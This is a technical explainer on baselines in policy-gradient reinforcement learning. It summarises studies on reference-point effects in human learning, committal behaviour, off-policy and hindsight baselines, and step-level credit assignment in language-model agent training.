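Subtracting a reference point becomes a problem when someone directly compares values learned against different reference points. In two experiments with 60 participants in total, *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues, 2018) found that people make such comparisons.

Participants repeatedly chose between two abstract symbols and learned from the payoffs which was better. The symbols always appeared in the same pairs. In two pairs, participants could win €1 or 10 cents, and in the other two they could lose €1 or 10 cents. One symbol in each pair led to the win or loss 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time. Otherwise, the payoff was zero. Each session had four new pairs, each shown 20 times.

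After two sessions, participants took a surprise test. It used all 28 pairings of the eight symbols from the last session, four times each, for 112 choices. Participants had to pick the symbol with the higher value, and they got no feedback, so they had to rely on what they had already learned.

The table compares each symbol's average payoff with the average of its pair, in cents:

| Symbol | Average payoff | Average of its pair | Difference |
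|---|---|---|---|
| Wins €1, 75% of the time | +75 | +50 | +25 |
| Wins €1, 25% | +25 | +50 | −25 |
| Wins 10 cents, 75% | +7.5 | +5 | +2.5 |
| Wins 10 cents, 25% | +2.5 | +5 | −2.5 |
| Loses 10 cents, 25% | −2.5 | −5 | +2.5 |
| Loses 10 cents, 75% | −7.5 | −5 | −2.5 |
| Loses €1, 25% | −25 | −50 | +25 |
| Loses €1, 75% | −75 | −50 | −25 |

Someone who remembered only the last column would make several costly mistakes, and participants made some of them. They chose the better 10-cent symbol in 71% of the test choices where it appeared, but the worse €1 symbol in only 41%, although the €1 symbol was worth more than three times as much. They also chose the symbol that lost 10 cents a quarter of the time more often than the one that won 10 cents a quarter of the time. The rates were apparently 56% and 42%, though the article prints the figures in the opposite order from its description. The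 reversals also appeared when participants chose directly between the two symbols in each comparison.

Participants still remembered something about absolute payoffs. Overall, they preferred symbols from the winning pairs and chose correctly more often than chance. Bavard and colleagues favoured a model that mixes absolute and relative values. The average weight on relative values was 0.44 during learning and 0.50 in the test, where 0 means fully absolute and 1 fully relative. The model's relative values are also rescaled by the size of the payoffs in each pair, but subtracting the pair's average is enough to reverse both of the rankings above.

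Participants who gave more weight to relative values chose better during learning in the 10-cent pairs, where the absolute stakes were small, but did worse in the final test. The relationship with test performance was stronger, with the weight accounting for 42% of the variation in accuracy on the test and 19% in the 10-cent pairs. The average weight during learning was 0.29 in the first experiment and 0.52 in the second, where half of the trials also showed what the other symbol would have paid.

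The reversal also appeared in an experiment reported in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, in which 75 people had to choose between the better options from losing contexts and the worse options from winning ones. They picked the more valuable option only 40% of the time, compared with 65% over the whole test. The paper offers a different explanation, that people add an internal reward to the payoff. Both kinds of model fit the choices adequately, so the evidence for the error is stronger than the evidence for either explanation.

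A trained policy avoids this error as long as it only makes the kinds of choices it was trained on. A softmax policy's probabilities in a situation depend only on the differences between the logits in that situation. Subtracting the same reference point from every reward in a situation changes all the actions' average rewards equally, so the best action stays the same. A policy trained on Bavard and colleagues' four pairs, with separate logits for each, would on average learn to pick the better symbol in every pair, and it would never have to choose between a 10-cent symbol and a €1 symbol.

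The error would appear if someone compared logits between tasks. Suppose a policy trains on the hard and easy tasks separately, each with its own exact baseline. In both tasks, the better action scores +1 and the worse one −1. The logit of the hard task's better action, which earns 3, rises, and that of the easy task's worse action, which earns 7, falls, so the comparison would favour the smaller reward. Bavard and colleagues describe their fully relative model as conceptually similar to a policy-gradient algorithm, because it records which option is better in its context, not how much each is worth.

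Training on the new choice fixes the problem. If the policy picks the 3-point and 7-point actions with equal probability, the average reward is 5, the signals are −2 and +2, and the policy learns to take the 7-point action. Without that training, a neural network that shares weights across situations would have to generalise, and its updates would give it no basis for choosing, because the two tasks produced exactly the same signals. The missing information is in the baselines, which are 2 for the hard task and 8 for the easy one when the actions in each are equally likely.

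## Does luck average out in a finite training run?

Under the plain update, luck averages out eventually, but a finite training run can end long before then. Some faster versions of the update can even settle permanently on a worse action after an unlucky start. Luck can affect a run even when its average effect is zero, because every update changes the policy, and the changed policy produces the next data.

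In the Safe/Gamble game, luck averages out quite slowly. At even odds with an exact baseline, the average update raises θ by 0.25 times the step size, while single updates have a standard deviation of 1.73 times the step size. Over n updates, the expected change in θ grows in proportion to n and its standard deviation in proportion to √n, so the two are equal after about 48 updates. If the steps are small enough that the policy stays near even odds, about one run in six will gamble less often after 48 updates than it did at the start. After 200 updates, about one run in fifty will.

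Smaller steps reduce the effect of luck but need more data. With a step size of 0.1, raising θ by 0.5 takes about 20 average updates and raises the probability of gambling from 50% to about 62%. Chance scatters θ by about 0.77, more than the increase itself. With a step size of 0.001, the same increase takes about 2,000 updates, and the scatter falls to about 0.08.

### Two actions that are equally good

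A policy can drift even when rewards involve no luck. Suppose actions A and B both always give a reward of 1, and p is the probability of A. Ignoring the step size, θ changes by (1 − b)(1 − p) after A and by −(1 − b)p after B. The expected change is zero for every p and every baseline b.

With a baseline of 1, nothing ever moves. With a baseline of 0, both actions score +1, so each play makes the sampled action more likely. With a baseline of 2, both score −1, so each play makes the sampled action less likely. The table shows where the policy stands after two plays from even odds, with a step size of 2 to make the effect visible:

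| Baseline | 73% of runs | 27% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% on one action | 61% on one action |
| 1 | 50% on each | 50% on each |
| 2 | 61% on one action | 92% on one action |

With a baseline of 0, the policy usually keeps shifting towards whichever action came up first. With a baseline of 2, it usually moves back towards an even split but occasionally jumps much further from it. The average of θ is zero in all three rows, and its standard deviation is the same for baselines 0 and 2.

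This contrast fades when steps are small, because the sum of many small updates depends mainly on their average and variance. Over 400 plays with a step size of 0.1, θ typically moves about 1 from its starting value under either baseline, which is enough to raise one action's probability from 50% to about 70%. So a baseline of 2 doesn't keep the policy near 50%, even though it makes most single updates point back in that direction.

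Luck has a similar effect even with an exact baseline. If Gamble won only half the time, it would be no better than Safe. Yet with a step size of 0.1, its scores of +5 and −5 would typically move θ by about 1 within roughly 40 plays.

### Equal variance, different results

In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) tested whether variance explains how a baseline affects learning. If one baseline is above the least-variance baseline b* and another is the same distance below it, their updates have equal variance, so any difference between their results must come from something other than variance.

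Their main examples use natural policy gradient, which for a softmax policy amounts to dividing each step by the probability of the sampled action:

θₐ ← θₐ + η × (r − b) / π(a)

This method learns much faster than the plain update when gradients are exact. With sampled actions, it lacks the factor 1 − π(a) that slows the plain update as the policy becomes certain.

The test problem had three actions with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy initially chose the worst action about 88% of the time and the best less than 1% of the time. Chung and colleagues ran 15 training runs with each baseline. With b* − 0.5, the policies quickly became almost deterministic, and some settled on the 0.7 action. With b* + 0.5, every run reached the best action, though sometimes more slowly. Some runs with b* also ended at the 0.7 action. With the value function as the baseline, which doesn't minimize variance,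 every run reached the best action.

A low baseline makes most scores positive, so the policy repeats what it has just done. Chung and colleagues call this *committal* behaviour. A high baseline makes most scores negative and moves the policy away from its recent choices.

They prove that commitment can be permanent in a game with two actions, which pay 1 and 0, and a fixed baseline below zero. Each play of the worse action then scores above zero and widens its lead by at least a constant amount. The chance of switching shrinks exponentially, so the policy may never switch. For example, if the chances of switching on successive plays were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the probability of never switching would be about 29%, but if they shrank more slowly, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, it would be zero. In simulations with a baseline of −1, the policy got stuck on the worse action in 5%, 14% and 22%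 of runs at three increasing step sizes.

A baseline that reduces the variance of the updates solves the problem in that game, but not in every game. In the three-action game, if the policy starts with equal probabilities, the least-variance baseline is about 0.57. The 0.7 action's reward is above this, so playing it makes it more likely. As its probability rises, the baseline falls towards 0.5, so each play keeps increasing the action's lead by at least a constant amount. The policy therefore has a positive probability of playing the 0.7 action forever. Any baseline between 0.7 and 1 prevents this, because only the best action's reward is then above the baseline. With such a baseline, the policy converges to the best action with probability 1, even though its updates have more variance.

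The rewards in these examples are fixed, so the only randomness is in the policy's choice of action. The examples still show that two baselines can lead to different results even if their updates have the same average and variance.

Chung and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a grid of four rooms, with a goal worth 1 in the furthest room and goals worth 0.6 and 0.3 in nearer ones. Averaged over 50 runs, lower baselines made policies deterministic sooner. With b* − 1, the policy got stuck without reaching any goal in the time allowed. Policies trained with larger baselines earned more but did not fully converge to the best route. The experiment used exact action values, so it isolates the effect of the baseline better than ordinary training would, but it doesn't show how large the effect is when a network must estimate them.

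### When does the best action win?

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023) explains why the value function works well as a baseline for natural policy gradient. Without a baseline, and with positive rewards, the method can settle permanently on a worse action. With the exact value V as the baseline, it reaches the best action with probability 1, and the expected shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The variance of the updates is unbounded in both cases, so lower variance can't be the explanation.

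This happens because V approaches the reward of whichever action dominates. When a policy plays one action almost all the time, that action's score is close to zero, so further plays barely increase its lead. The combined probability of the other actions then falls no faster than 1/t, as in the second series of switching chances above, so the policy eventually tries another. If it finds a better action, V rises above the dominant action's reward, and the dominant action's probability starts to fall.

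Noisy rewards make the conditions stricter, because bad luck can then make a good action less probable. Any constant step size works with fixed rewards, but with noisy rewards the proof by Mei, Chung and colleagues requires a step size proportional to the sampled action's probability and to the size of its true advantage, which a real trainer wouldn't know. They also leave open what happens when the baseline is only an estimate of V.

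Their simulation shows how long recovery can take. Among 20 actions, the best had an average reward of about 0.97 and the second-best about 0.95. Each time the best action was chosen, its reward was either −2.03 or 3.97, so luck moved it about 3 away from its average, which is about 150 times the gap between the two averages. The policy initially chose the second-best action about 88% of the time and stayed near that action for about eight million updates before it moved to the best one.

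The plain update has a stronger guarantee, even without a baseline. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) gave the first proof that it reaches the best action with a constant step size. That proof required small, problem-specific step sizes, and *Small steps no more* (2025) extended it to any constant step size. The update succeeds because the factor 1 − π(a) prevents the policy from becoming certain too quickly. The policy therefore keeps sampling at least two actions forever, and the accumulated progress eventually outgrows the accumulated noise.

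The guarantee covers single decisions with bounded rewards, a separate logit for each action and no two actions with the same average reward. It does not cover neural networks, tasks with many steps, or the two equally good actions above, where there is no progress to outweigh the noise.

The theorem also doesn't specify how long convergence takes. *Small steps no more* reports 10 runs of a million updates at each of four step sizes, on a problem with four actions. All the runs with step sizes of 1 and 10 converged quickly. One run with a step size of 100 and three with a step size of 1,000 were still far from the best action at the end. These runs would converge eventually, but a trainer who stopped after a million updates would have a policy that favoured the wrong action.

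### When the baseline lags behind

A running-mean baseline falls behind when the policy improves, because it includes rewards from when the policy was worse. If the average reward rises by g per play, the baseline ends up trailing by g/α, which is ten plays' worth of improvement with α = 0.1 and a hundred with α = 0.01. A plain average of all past rewards trails by half the total rise.

A baseline that lags behind an improving policy can give mediocre outcomes positive scores. Suppose the policy now chooses Safe and Gamble equally often, so V is 5.5, but the baseline is still 4.9. Safe then scores +0.1, so playing it makes it more likely, although it is the worse action. Wins at Gamble score even higher, and the average update still favours Gamble by the same amount as before. But the policy now repeats its recent choices more readily, as it does with Chung and colleagues' low baselines.

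The value function usually has some protection against this. As the policy favours high-reward actions more, V tends to rise above the least-variance baseline. In the earlier example, V was 2.8 and the least-variance baseline was 1.2. Chung and colleagues call V an optimistic baseline for this reason. An estimate that lags behind V loses some or all of that margin.

Lag has a limited effect if the baseline catches up. In the game where both actions give a reward of 1, suppose the baseline is a running mean that starts at 0 and the policy's step size is 0.1. The policy typically ends about 3 percentage points from even odds if the running mean's update rate α is 0.1, and about 9 points if α is 0.01. It stops moving once the baseline is close to 1. A group mean doesn't lag if the current policy made all the attempts.

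### Could a moving baseline cause mode collapse?

Mode collapse means that a model's responses narrow to a few favourites. Turner and Einhorn's forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* argues that changing value estimates may contribute to it, because they let the same reward reinforce the same response repeatedly.

In their example, a model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", which earns 1, or "party", which earns 0.5. The value estimate starts at 0 and has a learning rate of 1, so after each completion it equals the last reward. The algorithm adds each score, which is the reward minus the estimate, to the logit of the chosen word. "Wedding" first scores +1, and the estimate rises to 1. "Party" then scores −0.5, and the estimate falls to 0.5. The next "wedding" scores +0.5, although its reward is still 1. This cycle can repeat indefinitely, so the gap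 between the logits grows without limit.

Turner and Einhorn propose subtracting a separate prediction for the action taken, which they call action-conditioned TD error, or ACTDE. For a single decision, the score is r − q(a), where q(a) is the predicted reward for that action. In the example, "wedding" gains 1 logit and "party" gains 0.5 before their predictions match the rewards. The updates then stop, leaving "wedding" with a probability of about 62%.

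Once the predictions are accurate, this baseline cancels the advantage, so the policy keeps only what it learned before then. The final policy therefore depends on how fast the predictions improve. If their learning rate were 0.1 instead of 1, each word would gain ten times as much, and "wedding" would end at about 99%.

ACTDE can also make the policy depend heavily on luck. In the Safe/Gamble game with a learning rate of 1 and predictions that start at 0, Gamble's logit equals its last reward, and Safe's logit is 5 once the policy has played it. The policy would gamble 99.3% of the time after a win and 0.7% of the time after a loss. Turner and Einhorn's example avoids this because its rewards are fixed.

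Turner and Einhorn compared ACTDE with PPO on a small transformer that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous moves. PPO quickly learned the best strategy, which alternated between cooperating and defecting. ACTDE kept a mixture of moves, but its results varied between runs, and the researchers suspected it was slowly drifting towards choosing at random. They also tried to test language models on text adventures, but the models never learned to play well enough for a comparison.

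One commenter on the post blames the learning rate, because the true advantage of a fixed policy doesn't oscillate and only the moving-average estimate does. The commenter attributes mode collapse to too little exploration. Turner replies that ACTDE converges even with a constant learning rate, so the oscillating estimate did cause the collapse in his example. Another commenter objects that collapse is sometimes desirable, such as when one of the two actions is murder.

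The oscillation can speed up collapse, but collapse can happen without it. With an exact baseline, a softmax policy still moves towards always saying "wedding", because that word gets more reward. Turner and Einhorn note that the plain policy gradient also allows unlimited reinforcement. Turner later wrote that new evidence had made him less inclined to blame training on human feedback for mode collapse in language models, though he stood by the theoretical argument under its assumptions.

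### When the data come from an older policy

Language-model trainers often update a policy on responses that an earlier version generated. The baseline then affects the final policy as well as the path to it. The proof that the baseline is neutral relies on the gradient factors averaging to zero, which they do only when weighted by the current policy's probabilities.

Suppose the older policy chose action A with probability q and the current one chooses it with probability p. The average gradient factor is

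q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p

If both actions always give a reward of 1, the average update is (1 − b)(q − p) times the step size. The current policy moves towards the older one with a baseline of 0 and away from it with a baseline of 2. Only a baseline of 1 leaves the current policy unchanged.

The Safe/Gamble game shows how much this matters. If the older policy chose at even odds and training keeps using its data, the average update leads to these end points:

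| Baseline | Where the policy ends up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55% Gamble |
| 4 | 67% Gamble |
| 4.9 | 92% Gamble |
| 5.5 | Always Gamble |
| 8 | Always Gamble if it starts above 40%, always Safe if it starts below |

When the baseline b is below every action's average reward Q(a), the final probability of each action is proportional to its probability under the older policy times (Q(a) − b). A low baseline therefore produces a compromise between copying the old data and choosing the better action. A baseline that is too high can make the policy abandon the better action because the old data contain it more often than the current policy would choose it.

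The standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each update by the current probability of the action divided by its probability under the older policy. This restores the right weights, so the baseline cancels again. Chung and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient with this correction reaches the best action for any bounded baseline, even with noisy rewards. This holds as long as there is a single best action and the sampling policy doesn't reduce any action's probability too quickly. If ε is the smallest probability the sampling policy gives any action at update t, t × ε² must grow without limit.

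Importance sampling does not remove luck that is already in the data, because luck averages out only over fresh outcomes. If a trainer keeps reusing ten plays of Gamble that include only four wins, Gamble's average reward in that batch is 4, and repeated updates favour Safe. About one in six batches of ten plays has four wins or fewer.

Some methods shift the baseline on purpose. One is asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE), which Arnal and colleagues introduced in 2025 for training on older data. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) explains that AsymRE lowers the baseline from the group mean r̄ to r̄ − β. This raises each response's score by β, which is the same as adding a second training goal of imitating the older policy's responses regardless of reward. If every response in a group is correct, the ordinary group mean gives them all a score of zero, while AsymRE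 still reinforces each one.

*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the same interpretation and adds that the imitation term keeps the policy close to responses that the data cover, which guards against overestimating the reward of responses that the data hardly contain. There is also less reason to learn from the older policy's failures, since the current policy might not make the same mistakes. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) writes the shift with the opposite sign, as r̄ + δ, which would weaken the reinforcement of successes and doesn't match the other descriptions of AsymRE.

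The evidence that AsymRE improves results is mixed. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared it with GRPO on seven mathematics benchmarks in an off-policy setting. AsymRE averaged 48.4% and GRPO 46.4%. AsymRE scored higher on MATH500, with 79.2% against 70.2%, but lower on AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25. On AIME25, it scored 14.2% against 18.5%. The two methods differ in more than their baselines, so the comparison can't show how much of either gap comes from the shift.

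A group mean can also lose its balancing effect without any deliberate shift. The scores in a group add up to zero, but the training loss multiplies each score by the log-probability of its response. *ASymPO* (2026) points out that if training doesn't store the older policy's probabilities, responses with positive and negative scores can enter the loss at different scales. Either the positive or the negative responses can then dominate the loss and make training unstable.

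## How much luck can a better baseline remove?

A better baseline can remove luck that would have changed the reward by the same amount whatever action the policy chose. Luck that affects only some actions, such as the draw that decides whether Gamble wins, partly remains. How much luck a baseline removes in practice depends on what information it uses.

The table orders baselines by that information. "Shared" and "private" refer here to a group of attempts at the same task.

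| Baseline | Information used | Shared luck | Private luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running mean | Past rewards | Removes only what lasts long enough to enter the average | Removes none |
| Value function | The situation before the action | Removes none | Removes none |
| Group mean | Rewards of other attempts at the same task | Removes it if it changes every reward equally | Removes none, and adds some from the other attempts |
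| Input-dependent or hindsight baseline | Outside events after the action | Removes the average effect of the events it uses | Removes the average effect of the events it uses |

A value function removes no luck because it only corrects for differences between situations. A group mean adds a little noise because the other attempts have their own private luck. With eight equally noisy attempts, comparing one with the average of the other seven raises the variance due to private luck by a seventh.

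### Events after the action

Suppose an ice-cream seller chooses between the beach and the park each morning, with equal probability and without knowing the weather. The seller earns 12 at the beach on a dry day and 2 on a wet one, and 10 and 0 at the park. It rains on half the days, so average earnings are 6, and the value function is 6 every morning. A baseline that uses the day's weather would be 11 on dry days and 1 on wet ones.

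| Baseline | Beach, dry | Beach, wet | Park, dry | Park, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 every day | +6 | −4 | +4 | −6 |
| 11 if dry, 1 if wet | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Both baselines give the beach an average signal of +1 and the park −1, but the standard deviation of the update is five times its average with the first baseline and zero with the second.

*Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) develops this idea for tasks in which a random outside process, the "input", keeps affecting the results. In its main example, a policy sends each arriving job to one of two equally fast servers, and the reward falls as more jobs wait. The best policy always picks the shorter queue. When the baseline is a value function that depends only on the current queue lengths, a burst of large jobs just after a good choice pushes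 the return below the baseline, and the update makes that choice less likely.

Their input-dependent baseline is an average over the policy's actions with the outside events held fixed:

V(s, z) = Σₐ π(a | s) × Q(s, a, z)

Here z is the whole sequence of outside events from that moment on, and Q(s, a, z) is the average return after action a if those events occur. The policy can't use z, because most of it hasn't happened yet, but the trainer computes the baseline after the episode has ended and so can use it.

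The proof that the baseline doesn't bias the update applies the earlier proof to one sequence of events at a time. For any given z, V(s, z) is a fixed number, so it cancels. It also cancels on average over all possible sequences, as long as the policy's actions don't change how likely each sequence is. Job arrivals meet this condition if customers send jobs regardless of how long the queues are. If slow service drove customers away, the arrivals would depend partly on the policy's choices, and the baseline could take away credit that those choices deserved.

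A baseline that depends on a long sequence of events is hard to learn. Mao and colleagues first tried a network designed to read sequences, but it brought no significant improvement. They then replayed the same events in several attempts, so the attempts shared any luck in those events. One version trained a separate value function for each of ten fixed sequences. The other trained a general value function that could adapt quickly to a new sequence. It adapted on half of the attempts and supplied the baseline for the other half, and then the halves swapped roles, so that an attempt's own outcome did not affect its baseline.

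In the two-server example, the input-dependent baseline cut the variance of the gradient estimates by a factor of 50 and raised the test reward by 33%. Only the policy trained with it came close to the best policy. Mao and colleagues also tested a larger load-balancing task and a video-streaming task, in which the policy chooses the picture quality as network bandwidth varies. Policies trained with an ordinary value function as the baseline did worse than the best hand-written rules, while those trained with input-dependent baselines beat the rules and received 25–33% more reward than the policies trained with the ordinary value function.

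The gains were larger in some of the simulated robot tasks, which involved a walker in random wind, a running robot on floating tiles and an arm following a randomly moving target. Test rewards in these tasks were between 25% higher and three times as high. All of these tests used 100 input sequences that the policies had not seen in training, so the policies had not simply memorised the replayed events. The adaptable value function eventually did better than the ten separate ones, which Mao and colleagues attribute to its learning from more sequences.

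The method needs a simulator or recorded events that the trainer can replay. Mao and colleagues leave open how to learn such a baseline efficiently when events can't be repeated.

### What remains when the draw is known

In the ice-cream example, rain costs the seller 10 at either location, so the weather baseline removes all the luck. In the Safe/Gamble game, the draw affects the reward only when the policy plays Gamble. If the draw happens every round, even when the policy plays Safe, and the trainer records it, the baseline can depend on the draw. When the policy is equally likely to play Safe or Gamble, this baseline is 7.5 after a winning draw and 2.5 after a losing one.

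| Draw | Signal after Gamble | Signal after Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Winning (60%) | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Losing (40%) | −2.5 | +2.5 |

A lost Gamble still gets a penalty, but a smaller one than the −5.5 it gets with the value function. Safe always has the same result, but it now gets a penalty when the gamble would have won and a reward when the gamble would have lost. Gamble's average signal is still +0.5. The variance of the update falls only by half, from 3 to 1.5, even though the baseline fully accounts for the draw.

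The general rule follows from splitting luck into three parts:

r − Q(s, a) = [V(s, z) − V(s)] + [(Q(s, a, z) − V(s, z)) − (Q(s, a) − V(s))] + [r − Q(s, a, z)]

The first bracket is the effect of the events averaged over all the actions the policy might have taken. The baseline removes only this part. The second bracket is the extra effect on the action actually taken, and the third is luck that z does not include. For a winning Gamble at even odds, the luck of +4 splits into +2, +2 and 0. For a losing Gamble, the luck of −6 splits into −3, −3 and 0.

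### Hindsight baselines

Often nobody can list the outside events in advance, so Mesnard and colleagues train a network to extract useful information from the whole episode after it has ended. In their football example, Alice could only find out how good her teammate Megan was during the game. Suppose teams with a player like Megan win 90% of their games. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, their average result is 0.8, so Alice's actions would score +0.2 after a win instead of +1, and −1.8 after a loss instead of −1.

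This is valid because Alice's play did not make Megan a strong player. In general, the hindsight information must be independent of the current action, given the situation. Under that condition, Mesnard and colleagues prove that using this information leaves the expected update unchanged and makes the average squared signal no larger than with an ordinary value function.

Researchers had already used special cases of this idea. Mesnard and colleagues mention baselines that include other agents' simultaneous actions, or an opponent's private observations in the strategy game *StarCraft II*. The designers of those baselines had to work out for themselves which information was independent of the action.

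If hindsight information reveals the action, the baseline can change what the policy learns. Suppose Gamble wins only 40% of the time, so Safe is the better choice. Suppose also that, to excuse bad luck, the baseline depends only on whether the reward was zero. A reward of zero also reveals that the policy gambled.

When the policy picks Gamble and Safe equally often, the average reward is about 6.43 among nonzero outcomes and 0 among the rest. Subtracting these averages from the rewards gives a lost Gamble 0, a won Gamble +3.57 and Safe −1.43. Gamble's average signal is then +1.43, although its true advantage is −0.5. The average update favours Gamble whenever the probability of choosing it is between 0 and 1, so the policy ends up always choosing the worse action.

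Mesnard and colleagues also give a correction for hindsight information that depends on the action. It multiplies the baseline by the policy's probability of the action, divided by that action's probability given the information. The correction works only if the information never rules out an action the policy could have taken. A reward of zero, for example, rules out Safe. The correction can also add variance, so their main method tries to make the information independent of the action instead. One part of the system is trained to predict the action from the information, and training penalises the information to the extent that it improves the prediction.

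Mesnard and colleagues tested the hindsight method on a task in which the policy sees a number from −10 to 10 and should answer with the same number. The reward falls as the squared error grows, and random noise is added to it. Afterwards the algorithm receives feedback that mixes the number, the answer and the noise. As the noise grew, an ordinary policy gradient did much worse, while the hindsight method was mostly unaffected. But the hindsight method did worse with very little noise than with more. The information it used was not perfectly independent of the answer, so it treated part of the policy's own effect as chance. Weakening the penalty that encourages this independence made performance much worse. In the extreme case, the baseline accounts for the whole reward, so every learning signal is zero and the policy learns nothing, which Mesnard and colleagues compare to learned helplessness.

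In a longer test with three rooms, the policy could pick up a key in the first, collect ten apples in the second and, if it had the key, open a door in the third for a reward of 1. In the noisy version, each episode's apples were worth either 1 or 10 apiece, so luck changed the total by 90 points for a policy that collected them all. The hindsight method learned to fetch the key quickly and consistently, while a standard method with an ordinary value function needed around three billion steps to open the door 80% of the time. When apples were always worth 1, both methods solved the task.

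### Estimating luck itself

One can also estimate the luck term and subtract it. Pan and Schölkopf, who treat the environment as a second player, express the total return G of an episode as

G = V(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ × [A(sₜ, aₜ) + γ × B(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

V(s₀) is the average return from the starting situation and A is the advantage, the skill part. The luck part, B, is the value of the situation that actually followed minus the average value of the situations that could have followed:

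B(s, a, s′) = V(s′) − E[V(s′) | s, a]

The equation holds because the advantage is r + γ × E[V(s′) | s, a] − V(s). Adding γB replaces the expected value of the next situation with the value of the one that actually occurs, which leaves r + γV(s′) − V(s). When we sum these terms over the episode, discounting each step, every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so only G − V(s₀) remains.

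If we treat winning and losing as new situations worth 10 and 0, B is +4 after a win and −6 after a loss, as before. Subtracting B from the reward gives 6 every time, which removes all the luck, including the part specific to Gamble. B depends on the action, but it averages to zero for each action, so it introduces no bias.

This only works if the algorithm knows the chance of winning. If it wrongly assumed 50%, its luck terms would be +5 and −5, and every Gamble would come out as 5, the same as Safe. This error biases the comparison between the actions, whereas an ordinary baseline error cancels on average.

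Pan and Schölkopf use the equation to learn advantages, not directly as a baseline. Their method estimates V, A and B together so that the equation fits recorded episodes. It requires A to average to zero over the policy's actions, and B over the situations that might follow. The equation holds for every episode, whichever policy produced it, so the method can learn from old data without importance sampling. But it needs a model of what might happen next, which adds computation and settings to tune.

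They compared versions of the method on five simplified Atari games, some deterministic and some random, with 20 runs per setting. In the deterministic games, adding the luck term made no difference, as expected. In the random games, the version with both terms did best, followed by the one with only the skill term and then the one with neither. Tree Backup, a standard method for learning from old data, matched the skill-and-luck methods in the deterministic games but did only slightly better than the version with neither term in the random ones. These experiments measure how well the methods learn from old data, so they support modelling luck but do not isolate its effect on a baseline.

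### Rerunning the episode

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* estimates what would have happened if the policy had acted differently. The method reruns an episode with some actions replaced by fresh samples from the policy, and compares the new return with the original. It reuses the original random outcome at any step where the situation and action are the same as before, so noise from those steps appears in both returns and cancels. It draws new outcomes at all other steps, so luck at those steps still affects the comparison.

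The method then uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory, to divide the difference among the actions. Each action's share is its average contribution across the different sets of other actions that might be replaced along with it. In the paper's Skill-versus-Luck test, for example, the first action chooses between a skill branch and a luck branch. On the skill branch, the last action earns 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. On the luck branch, the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the policy does next.

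Suppose the policy chooses at random, picks the skill branch and gets the last action right. Without noise or discounting, the average return would be 0.75 if we resampled only the first action, 0.5 if we resampled only the last, and 0.5 if we resampled both. The Shapley rule gives the first action a credit of 0.125 and the last a credit of 0.375. These add up to 0.5, the amount by which the return exceeded the policy's average.

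On the luck branch, the last action gets no credit because it doesn't affect the reward. But by the same calculation, the first action, which chose the branch, gets +0.25 if the reward is 1 and −0.25 if it is 0. A single episode therefore still rewards or penalises the choice of branch according to luck, although this averages to zero over many episodes.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* ran its full test with 100 steps and 50 runs per setting. The method's lead over its rivals appeared when every reward included noise with a standard deviation of 3, a setting where REINFORCE and PPO failed. This setting is hard because the noise over 100 steps gives the total reward a standard deviation of almost 30, while the two branches differ by at most 0.5. The method needs one extra rollout per episode, which doubles the work, but the paper reports that it learned in at most a quarter as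 many episodes.

The advantage is less clear in a second test, where the policy had to make a long series of correct choices without taking an early reward. The method again needed fewer episodes than the other methods, but with 16 reruns per episode it did not save simulation steps overall. Like the input-dependent baseline, it also requires rerunning the environment, which is easier in a small simulated task than on the live web.

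### What a group of language-model attempts shares

A language-model agent might search the web, read pages and run code over dozens of steps before it gets a single reward. A group of attempts at the same task shares the instructions, the starting point and usually the grading method, but the policy's random choices differ between attempts, and the environment may too.

A tool failure can therefore be either kind of luck. If a search tool is down for all eight attempts and they all fail, every reward equals the group mean and the outage has no effect on the policy. If the tool fails in only one attempt, and that attempt scores 0 while the other seven score 1, the group mean is 0.875. The unlucky attempt gets an advantage of −0.875, and plain group-based training makes every step in it less likely, including the good ones. A web page that changes between attempts has the same kind of effect.

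Even without such failures, one score for a whole attempt is a poor measure of its individual steps. In *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) examined early training on ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks in a text-based environment. About 22% of the steps in failed attempts made progress towards the goal, and GRPO penalises these steps. It also reinforces the roughly 65% of steps in successful attempts that made no progress.

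### Comparing actions from the same state

Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO), which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a comparison between individual steps. It looks for moments when several attempts, or the same attempt at different times, reached an identical state. It then compares the discounted return after each of those steps with their average:

score of a step = score of the whole attempt + ω × score within the same-state group

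The weight ω sets how much the local comparison counts. A separate, optional step divides both scores by the spread of the returns.

The local comparison excludes luck from before the shared state. If one attempt lost time to a failed search and then reached the same product page as the others, GiGPO compares what each did from that page onwards. Everything afterwards still counts, including the policy's later choices.

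*AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from WebShop, a simulated online shop. In two attempts to buy a snack, the agent selected the correct flavour from the same product page. It completed the purchase in 8 steps in one attempt, but in the other it went back to browse more pages and needed 23. GiGPO gave the same correct click a score of +3.33 in the shorter attempt and −1.51 in the longer one.

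AdaStep replaces the fixed weight ω with one for each state. It starts from an exact split of the variance of returns in that state:

variance of returns = variance between the actions' averages + average variance within each action

The weight is the first term's share of the total. It is close to 1 when differences in returns come mostly from the choice of action, and close to 0 when they come mostly from later events. In the Safe/Gamble game at even odds, the two terms are 0.25 and 12, so the weight is about 0.02.

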